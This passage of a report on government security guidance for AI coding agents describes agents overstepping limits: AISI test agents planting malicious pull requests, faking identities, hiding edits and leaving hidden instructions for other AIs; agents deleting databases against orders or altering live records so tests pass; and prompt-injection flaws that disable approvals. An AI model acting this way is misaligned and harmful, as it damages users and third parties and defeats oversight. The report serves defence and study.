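Its appendix lists security measures that organisations should have in place before they introduce agents. It cites well-known frameworks for secure software development, including one from NIST and another called SLSA, which is about protecting software from tampering between source code and release. The agencies cite these for people who are building an agent or adding one to an application, and do not discuss an agent that itself writes and releases software. A software team could still immediately adopt two of the appendix's recommendations,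 which are to use a sandbox and to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For an overnight run, the agent's key would stop working once it has opened its pull request.

The final part of the guide covers research. The agencies say that existing catalogues of AI attacks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents, and that current tests of agent security can give different results after minor changes in wording. They therefore recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may each work correctly. This method suits coding agents well because downloading a package, running the tests and holding a key are all ordinary, but together they let a malicious package steal the key.

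### The July 2026 test runs

Less than three months after the guide appeared, agents in a British government test attacked real people and organisations through a coding platform. The test was a security exercise run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced AI models for the government. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent worked in a cyber range, a network that imitates real systems, and had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, on one existing range and one new one.

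AISI made the test unusually permissive in two ways. It gave the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, adds that the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The prompt did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

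On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A review of the transcripts then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It opened a pull request, researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. A human maintainer refused the change.

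The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It tried to leave hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it left behind.

These runs matter to software teams because the agents used an ordinary pull request to attack and treated other people's coding agents as possible targets. A maintainer can no longer assume that a persistent unknown contributor is a person, and a coding agent that reads a contribution may be reading text written to control it.

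The numbers are a poor guide to how often this would happen in normal use. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but the runs were not independent, because some later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the actions also came from one sustained line of activity. AISI adds that, in several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. Faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on real people and not in a fictional test.

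None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. The virtual machines kept them away from AISI's internal systems, but AISI had given them internet access, so the sandbox did not protect anyone outside AISI. The Five Eyes agencies had already listed outgoing traffic among the actions that may need human approval. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person instead of a technical barrier.

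### The NCSC's interim advice

Britain's NCSC published practical advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems did things their operators had not authorised. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, places it directly after AISI's report. The NCSC called the advice interim and said formal guidance would eventually replace it.

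The NCSC asks organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. Some agents only make suggestions, while others can change live systems with little or no human involvement. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC distinguishes between having a human in the loop, on the loop (watching the agent and able to step in) and out of the loop (as in an unattended run). For higher-risk work, the NCSC wants human oversight, named people responsible for the agent and real-time monitoring.

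The NCSC also advises organisations to write instructions that set out what the agent may do, what it must never do, and when it should stop and ask. On long tasks, an important restriction could be lost when the software compresses the earlier part of the conversation, as Codex does, so the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions. It stresses that prompts alone are not enough and that technical controls must back them up.

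Sandboxing is the most detailed part of the advice. Turner reports that the NCSC wants agents always to work in a sandbox, while Mascellino reports that it recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments. The two accounts are compatible if every agent needs some isolation and riskier ones need more. The NCSC gives organisations two scales for judging how well they isolate agents. The network scale has four levels, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no outside connection and a locally hosted model at the top. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on separate, dedicated hardware.

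A coding agent whose model runs on the vendor's servers cannot reach the top of the network scale, because it must contact the model. For agents that need some access, the NCSC recommends denying connections by default and permitting only those on an allow list. Where a list is not precise enough, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) can inspect each connection and refer anything outside the agreed limits to a person. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find and exploit weaknesses in its own sandbox, so it advises using several layers of isolation and testing them regularly.

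Each agent should have an identity separate from those of people and other systems, and only the permissions it needs. BSI and ANSSI had not specified whose credentials a tool acting for a programmer should use. The NCSC counts every key, token and logged-in session the agent can reach when assessing the damage the agent could do. It mentions SSH keys, which developers commonly use to access servers and repositories.

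The agency's best suggestion for coding agents is to have a proxy handle the credentials they need. The proxy can add the key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so an agent could push its branch without ever seeing the key or being able to send it to an attacker. The agent could still push something harmful through the proxy, so the proxy's permissions have to be narrow.

The most direct advice on unattended runs, reported by Turner, is that organisations may at first want to run agents while staff are present, and extend this to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. Before an overnight run, a team following this advice would assign the agent similar tasks during the day, study the logs and then decide whether to let it work alone. The logs should include the agent's transcripts and the sandbox's network traffic, and where possible nobody should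 be able to alter them.

Organisations must also be able to halt an agent immediately. Stopping its program may not be enough, so the NCSC recommends controls that cut off its access to the network and the model. Speed matters for a coding agent because its pull request may already have started another system, such as a build pipeline. Halting the agent does not stop that pipeline, so a team would need a separate way to stop it.

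Neither Mascellino nor Turner mentions coding agents in his account of the advice. The NCSC aims it mainly at organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. A company whose programmers run agents on their own laptops may not think the advice applies to it, although a laptop full of keys is riskier than most environments a security team would design.

It is unconfirmed whether the NCSC has released the formal guidance. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a later publication on a different subject, how defenders can use agents themselves. In that publication, Chismon, who also wrote the agency's post on vibe coding, offers a way to estimate the risk of defensive actions and automate the safest ones first. The safest actions often only advise a person and change nothing. He also says that more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk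 actions really are low risk. This is a weakness in the Five Eyes rule, which requires organisations to judge now which actions are low risk.

### Singapore's coding use case

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) treats software development as a use of agents. Its *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the agency's general guidelines on AI security, includes "app development and coding assistants" among its practical examples, along with systems that sign up new clients and systems that detect fraud. CSA calls the coding tools assistants, but the addendum is about systems that plan and act, so the example probably extends to what most vendors now call agents.

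CSA opened a public consultation on the addendum on 22 October 2025, six months before the Five Eyes guide, and its announcement named the coding example. The consultation closed on 31 December, and the current version of the addendum dates from 17 June 2026.

The addendum recommends that system owners map an agent's workflow and find the points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. It offers controls for each stage of the system's life and shows how to apply them at different levels of autonomy. This suits coding agents better than a rule about low-risk tasks, because owners examine each step instead of the task as a whole. The table below, which is not CSA's own example, applies the method to the invented overnight run and adds advice from the Five Eyes guide and the NCSC.

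| Step in the run | What an attacker might control | Advice that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the issue and its comments | Text pasted from a stranger's email | Filter inputs for hidden instructions and consider how far to trust each source (Five Eyes) |
| It downloads a package | The package's code or its deceptive name | Check where components come from (Five Eyes); deny connections by default (NCSC) |
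| It runs the tests | Whatever the package does when it runs | Use a sandbox with several layers of isolation (NCSC) |
| It pushes its branch | The key, if the agent can see it | Use short-lived credentials and let a proxy add them (NCSC) |
| It opens a pull request, which may start the build pipeline | The pipeline's own credentials | Require human approval for high-impact actions (Five Eyes) |

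The controls in the middle three rows can work without anyone supervising. The control in the first row is weaker because a filter may miss a cleverly written instruction. The control in the last row works only if the team has recognised that starting a pipeline is a high-impact action. This is easy to overlook because opening a pull request can start one, and programmers routinely open pull requests just to ask for an opinion.

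CSA has also published an advisory on autonomous agents that names OpenClaw, one such product. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, the agency recommends least privilege, regular updates, human approval and the use of trusted "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The advice on skills resembles older advice on software packages, because in both cases a user installs and runs something written by a stranger.

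Singapore's CSA is more doubtful than its Five Eyes counterparts that existing methods will be enough. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to manage AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks because AI systems are still IT systems, though they concede that rules made for people do not always apply to agents. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper by CSA and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient. The coding example supports both positions. A sandbox and a short-lived key are conventional controls, and they would limit the damage from most of the steps in the table. But a conventional access check establishes only whether the agent may read the issue and push the branch, not whether it is pushing the branch because its developer asked for a repair or because a stranger's email told it to.

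## United States standards and incident guidance for AI agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards that US federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt voluntarily. NIST is mostly adapting its existing frameworks to agents one at a time, whereas Singapore's CSA began with the steps an agent takes. Several NIST projects affect coding agents, and most are unfinished.

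An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI agent" in a newer NIST document can be an ordinary AI agent. The order also renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI systems, to CAISSI. Documents from before the order keep the old name.

### Secure software and secure models

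Much of NIST's advice to programmers rests on its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF, SP 800-218). The SSDF groups its practices under four aims: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software and respond to vulnerabilities. It mostly describes results, such as code that is protected from tampering, and leaves the method to the organisation. A company can therefore hold an agent's pull request to the same practices as a programmer's.

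In July 2024 NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), a profile that adapts the framework to AI. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence lists it among the institute's cybersecurity work on AI (NCCoE, 2026). The profile is for companies that make AI models, companies that build those models into products, and organisations that buy the products. It covers things an ordinary software project does not have, such as training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). For example, it advises model makers to check the data for tampering and protect the weights from theft.

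SP 800-218A covers the development of software that is or contains an AI model, although its title could mislead someone looking for advice on coding agents. When an AI system writes the software, the repository, keys, packages and machine it works on need protection. An agent whose maker followed the profile perfectly could still install a malicious date-handling package overnight, because the attack doesn't change the model. The profile also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. The billing company in the overnight example could use it to draw up questions for the agent's vendor, but would need other advice on running the agent.

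### Control overlays

Some of that advice should eventually come from NIST's control overlays. The overlays build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, from which federal agencies select the ones each system needs. NIST provides standard selections, called baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology or situation. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance.

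The catalogue's control for least privilege, for example, is written for every kind of system. An overlay for agents could explain that a coding agent's credential should cover one repository and expire at the end of the task. This would especially help government security officers, because auditors check federal systems against these controls.

NIST started its COSIS project in 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it after the executive order. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases. One covers a single agent and another covers several agents working together. The other three cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI and the developers of AI systems. The overnight run would come under the single-agent case. If one agent planned the repair, a second wrote it and a third reviewed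 it, the multi-agent case would apply.

The project page groups the use cases by type of system and does not name coding agents as an example. It refers readers to the August 2025 concept paper for fuller descriptions.

In early December 2026, the only overlay draft on the page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST had released on 8 January for discussion at a workshop. Predictive AI estimates or classifies things, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent, and usually takes no action itself. An outline comes before the first full public draft. More than fifteen months after the concept paper, NIST had published no draft controls for either kind of agent system.

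### Agent standards and identity

CAISI, which has also measured how well attacks on AI agents work, asked the public in January 2026 for information on how to secure agents. The comment period closed on 9 March. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), dated the same day and written by FDD, a Washington research institute, is mainly about the government's own use of agents. It argues that agents could speed up the federal bureaucracy but that careless deployment would be dangerous. CAISI can draw on submissions like this for later guidance, but they are not official advice.

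On 17 February, while the request was still open, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. According to slides from NCCoE (2026), the initiative also includes listening sessions on what prevents organisations from adopting agents in healthcare, financial services and education. Leaving out software development makes sense for a study of barriers, since programmers took up agents quickly, but the sessions are unlikely to produce much advice for them.

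The NCCoE's own work on identity is more immediately relevant. In February 2026, the NCCoE published a concept paper on agent identity (which agent is making a request) and authorisation (what that agent may do), and took comments until 2 April. According to the slides, agents may get into systems they should not, accumulate permissions over time (access creep), leak private information or do things that nobody approved or intended. When agents use people's credentials, organisations may also lose non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action.

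Non-repudiation means being able to prove who did something, so that they can't plausibly deny it later. If the overnight agent works through its developer's account, the repository records its changes under the developer's name. An investigator would then have trouble telling whether the developer or the agent made a harmful change. An agent identity, which is an account and credentials used by only one agent, would distinguish the agent's changes from the developer's.

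Access creep happens more slowly. A developer might let the agent read a second repository for one task and forget to remove the permission, then do the same with a test database a month later. Each grant was reasonable at the time, but together they give the agent far more access than a date-format repair requires. A separate identity lets the company see these permissions in one place, though someone still has to review them.

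The NCCoE's slides from May still present identity standards and best practices as something "we need", so IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* overstates the progress when it describes the concept paper as detailing best practices. David Soto, head of information security at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He wants agencies to revise existing policies to explain what each one means when an agent does the work, which is roughly what the overlays are meant to do.

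### The DevSecOps project

NIST's closest work to coding agents is its DevSecOps project, run by its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). DevSecOps means building security into every stage of making, releasing and running software. According to NIST, Executive Order 14306 directed it to form a consortium and demonstrate best practices based on the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). NIST has released the first part of the resulting guide, SP 1800-44.

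The NCCoE's guides are more concrete than most agency guidance on agents. The centre builds working examples from commercial products and documents them so that others can copy them. Its previous project was on zero trust, a design in which systems check each request for access instead of trusting everything inside the company network. NCCoE (2025) reports 19 working builds from that project, with technology from 24 organisations. But the project ran from July 2021 to December 2024, much longer than coding agents took to go from research previews to everyday products.

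The NCCoE opened its latest draft, *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), for comment on 24 September, with a deadline of 9 November. The draft includes a general model of software development and maps each SSDF practice to the phase where it belongs. It also describes example systems and tests of them in set scenarios. The project uses zero trust to enforce least privilege, and initially covers closed-source software that companies develop in the cloud. That scope would include the billing company's private repository if the company develops in the cloud, but not the kind of public project that an agent attacked in AISI's July tests.

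The draft's executive summary presents AI as a way to automate repetitive tasks such as integrating, testing, deploying and monitoring code. This description fits a build pipeline better than an agent. A pipeline follows steps its owners wrote, which they can inspect before anything runs. An agent chooses its next step partly from what it has just read, so its owners can restrict what it can access but can't review the whole sequence of steps in advance.

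The NCCoE's plans have included agents since at least August 2025. At a webinar that month, NIST's Alper Kerman said the project included AI because it was now used frequently, and that NIST would demonstrate how to use it securely (Beard, 2025, *NIST hears feedback on incorporating AI, zero trust into software development guidance*). The NCCoE slides for the webinar list agents among the AI components of the planning phase, alongside the ticketing system where teams record bugs and requests. In the overnight run, that kind of system holds the issue containing text from a stranger's email, so even an agent that only helps with planning would read that text.

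The project's next phase, the subject of a webinar on 28 October 2026, examines agents that develop, build and test software. It is the first part of NIST's work to focus mainly on coding agents. The SSDF is a good starting point for the NCCoE, but several of its practices are harder to apply when an agent does the work.

The SSDF recommends that organisations protect their development environments and keep them separate. For the overnight agent, that means a virtual machine with no route to the live billing system. The SSDF also recommends obtaining secure third-party components. A company could do this by giving an unattended agent an internal package source that holds only approved packages.

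Code review is a harder problem because a model that reviews an agent's work may miss the same flaws the agent did. A demonstration could plant flaws in code and measure how many of them human and machine reviewers each catch. The results would help companies choose between the two more than a general instruction to review the code would.

The draft acknowledges staff from GitLab, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which all sell AI coding products. Their knowledge of these tools should make the examples realistic. But they also have an interest in controls that their employers' products already meet, so outside comments on the next draft will matter.

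### Ten practices for rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which advises organisations on what to do when an agent exceeds its task. That summer, several AI companies had said their models had escaped test environments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The document contains ten voluntary practices for five stages of an incident. It advises organisations to prepare technical controls and staff, monitor their agents, and test the monitors. When something goes wrong, it advises them to preserve evidence and shut the activity down, then prove that containment works before restarting. The last three practices cover informing affected parties, the government and the public.

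The Five Eyes guide, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, came out more than five months before the document, so National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is wrong to call the document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. The article also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. This is more plausible, because courts and insurers have few other official texts on this kind of incident.

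The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA says the guidance is particularly for unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents. A company that lets a commercial coding agent work overnight is therefore a secondary audience, although its agent also does long tasks with little supervision.

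The central term is "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or the arrangements for human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable risk of one.

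According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary directed them. If hidden text in the customer's email makes the overnight agent leak a key, the injection is the primary cause and the leak is not a control incident under this definition. If the agent finds the key and uses it without such prompting, that is a control incident. The distinction helps researchers study why models overstep. It is less useful to the billing company when it first discovers that the key has been leaked or misused, because it doesn't yet know the cause and has to preserve the same evidence and revoke the same access in either case.

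The distinction can also put two victims of one event into different categories. In AISI's July tests, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. For AISI, this was an agent acting without instruction, but it would have been a prompt injection for a company whose coding agent read and obeyed the text. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The practices do call for operators to notify the people they have harmed and share timelines and transcripts with them. But they are written mainly for operators, so they offer less to someone whose repository receives an unknown agent's pull request.

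NIST is considering splitting SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, into two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan comes from a report NIST published on 2 November about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST also expects to write related guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

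Under the advice on monitoring, organisations that use one model to supervise another should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it, and should test their monitors accordingly. They can also place "canaries", decoys such as a fake password file that no legitimate task requires. An agent that opens one has probably gone beyond its task, and the alarm doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A coding team could add a canary to its agent's virtual machine in a few minutes.

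### When the overnight run goes wrong

Suppose the overnight agent can't finish its tests because the test database rejects its password. It searches the virtual machine, finds a key to the live billing database in an old configuration file, and uses it to change some customer records so that the tests pass. It then opens its pull request. Nobody told it to do this, and the company clearly meant it to stay away from live data, so the event is a control incident.

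IT Brew reports that in May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. It responded by deleting the company's entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

Investigators would need more than the pull request to reconstruct what happened at the billing company that night. The practices call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning, as well as sandbox and network logs and a record of the actions that the software rejected. Records of rejected actions are easy to discard because those actions did no damage, but here they would show the agent trying the test database, failing, and starting to look for another way in.

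Two common features of coding agents could destroy this evidence. The harness may shorten the conversation when it gets too long, so the company should save the full transcript outside the agent's prompt. The virtual machine may also be deleted when the task ends. The practices recommend single-use machines where possible, because an agent cannot leave anything on them for its next run, but they also recommend preserving the environment for investigators. To do both, the system has to copy the logs elsewhere during the run and save a snapshot of the machine after an alarm.

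The practices also mention preserving the model's weights, but the billing company cannot do this because the vendor holds them. It can record the exact model version, settings and tool configuration, and ask the vendor to keep the rest. The logs may contain customers' billing details, so the company's lawyers should decide before an incident how long to keep the logs. National Law Review gives similar advice about retention and privacy rules.

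The company would next have to cut off the agent's access by revoking the live database key, the credential used to push the branch and any other key or session the agent used. Shutting down the virtual machine would not be enough, because a copied key also works from other machines. Participants in NIST's workshop made the same point about agents connected to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A separate identity for the agent would help here too, because if the agent had been using its developer's account, revoking its access would also lock out the developer.

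Under the practices, operators should pause similar agents and investigate whether they were involved or have the same control failure. Any other agents that start from a copy of the same virtual machine have the same old configuration file and key, so the company should stop them until it has removed the file. It should also halt any build pipeline that the pull request started.

The code is the easiest part to roll back because the team can close the pull request without merging it. The team should also check whether the agent changed AGENTS.md or the build scripts, because a later run could follow those changes. It has to delete anything the pipeline built from the branch, and it should rebuild the agent's environment from a verified copy. Restoring the customer records requires a backup from before the run, stored where the agent's credentials can't reach it, as the PocketOS case shows.

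Restoring the database will not undo every effect. If the company has already sent out wrong bills based on the altered records, it will have to tell the customers. Under the practices, it should also notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised. It should then make any report the law requires. It can also voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA what the agent did and why, since those agencies want to learn about the unsanctioned actions as well as the damage.

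Before the next overnight run, the company should show that its monitors, network restrictions and shutdown controls work, and that the new ones would have caught this incident. The practices suggest replaying the agent's recorded actions. The team can feed the recorded tool calls to the new controls one by one and see whether they block the connection to the live database. Giving the agent the same task again would be a poor test, because the model may act differently and never look for the key.

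## Agents that run commands

To fix the date bug, the overnight agent has to run the billing program's tests, so it sends the harness a command to start them. Companies already run agents overnight like this. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one user describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests.

### What a command inherits

When one program starts another, the new program normally runs under the same user account. It also receives a copy of the first program's environment variables, which are named values that often include passwords and keys. If an agent works in a terminal on the developer's laptop, a test command it runs can therefore do nearly everything the developer can do there.

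NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the chipmaker's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It notes that a developer's machine commonly holds API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials in the home folder, tokens in project files, and SSH keys. An agent can use a saved cloud login just as the developer can. It can also use the machine's network connection, which may lead to internal systems that trust anyone inside the company.

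The date-format tests need only the repository, a few packages and a test database. In the hypothetical run, the agent works on a virtual machine, which starts with much less on it than a laptop. But Claude Code and Codex CLI run in the developer's own terminal by default.

Reviewing the code in the morning is too late to stop a command that uploaded a key or emptied a database overnight, and that command may not have changed any line in the pull request. BSI and ANSSI's advice to check generated code protects the program the company releases, but not the machine the agent used or the systems that machine could reach.

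### The Replit deletion

Telling an agent what it must not do is the easiest precaution, but it can fail, as a case from July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on the vibe coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work, Replit's agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

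The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, and no software enforced it. The preview and live versions of Lemkin's app also shared a database, so an agent with ordinary development access could delete live records. Lemkin had assumed the two versions used separate databases.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he did (Fortune, 2025). The Stack dismissed the incident as largely a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. That is a fair comment on the size of the loss, but the agent did run a destructive command that its user had forbidden.

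Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but it also thought the platform still had no way to enforce a true code freeze. Separation is the stronger fix because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions.

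The problem persists with newer models. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a live environment for a test one and destroying its database. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt holds a command until a person agrees to it. That person can catch a danger that no rule anticipated, but only if they read and understand the command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied, a problem known as approval fatigue. The figure was 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Because most commands are harmless, a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't show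 how many users read the commands.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one of the approval prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

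Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers were working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own work might do better. In this test, though, combining the two checks would have helped little. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

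This is a problem for the Five Eyes guide, which relies on human approval for high-stakes actions. Approval may work better if requests are rare and concern larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

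Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or turned off prompts for shell commands.

When an agent runs overnight, no one is available to approve its commands, so a classifier may be the only check on each one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

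*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, focused on this weakness, using tasks with a clear purpose but uncertain scope or risk, such as a request to clean up branches that does not say which ones. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%, according to a summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some got through because the classifier does not check file edits inside the project, but it also missed 70.3% of the risky actions it did check.

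The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the 81% miss rate doesn't apply to everyday work. They also tested auto mode before Anthropic improved it. But together, the three tests suggest that the classifier is good at recognising obviously dangerous commands and much worse at judging what the user has agreed to. A developer can help by writing a precise task, since "delete these three local branches" leaves less to interpret than "clean up".

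### Command allow lists and the Copilot flaw

A command allow list works without a developer present. It suits commands that do one predictable thing, such as listing files, but is much weaker for commands that run other code. If the list permits the test command, the agent can write any code into a test and run it. Permitting Python creates the same problem, because a Python program can delete files or open network connections.

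NVIDIA explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor or control what that command then starts. Attackers therefore often use an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. Claude Code's auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass its classifier.

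Approval settings are usually stored in a file, and an agent can edit files. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, whose earlier work on Copilot had been cited by BSI and ANSSI, published a flaw in Copilot's agent, catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. The agent could change files in the project folder without asking, including the editor's settings file, where one setting turned off approval for commands. Hidden instructions in something the agent read could lead it to change that setting and then run commands on the developer's machine without asking for approval. Microsoft released a fix the same month.

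Neither permission looked unreasonable on its own, since developers want an agent to edit project files and Copilot asked before it ran commands. The mistake was to keep the rules for running commands where Copilot could edit them.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block agents from writing to any configuration file, wherever it is, even if a user approves the change. A person who wants to change such a file has to edit it directly. The Five Eyes guide leaves approval rules to designers or operators and doesn't mention configuration files, so a team could believe it was following the guide while running an agent that could rewrite its own limits.

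Claude Code had a related weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers sent Anthropic three reports of code that could run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a pull request, and a settings file in it started a command before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

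### File and network sandboxes

A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits what a command can reach, whatever the command's name, and applies the same limits to every program the command starts. In the overnight run, the tests could change files only in the billing repository and contact only approved addresses.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without a network limit, an agent could send out any key it can read, and without a file limit, it could change the files the sandbox relies on and then get network access. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files only in the working folder and sends its network traffic through a proxy that checks each destination.

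Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure does not show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts should still improve safety somewhat, because people refuse dangerous commands more often when they have seen fewer requests.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with malicious instructions disguised as routine setup steps. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks based on the user's intentions had no basis for blocking this, since the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have worked.

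Sandboxes also have gaps, often because some tools run outside them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, but its file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the user's machine. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox.

Approving an address can also allow more than the operator intended. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, had permission to contact Anthropic's servers because it could not function without them. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now says that putting an address on an allow list grants access to every function available there. Its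 revised proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential.

If the billing company lets the overnight agent contact GitHub to push its branch, the agent may also be able to publish the company's code in someone else's repository. To prevent this, the company would need a proxy that checks the repository and branch as well as the address.

### Disposable machines and short-lived credentials

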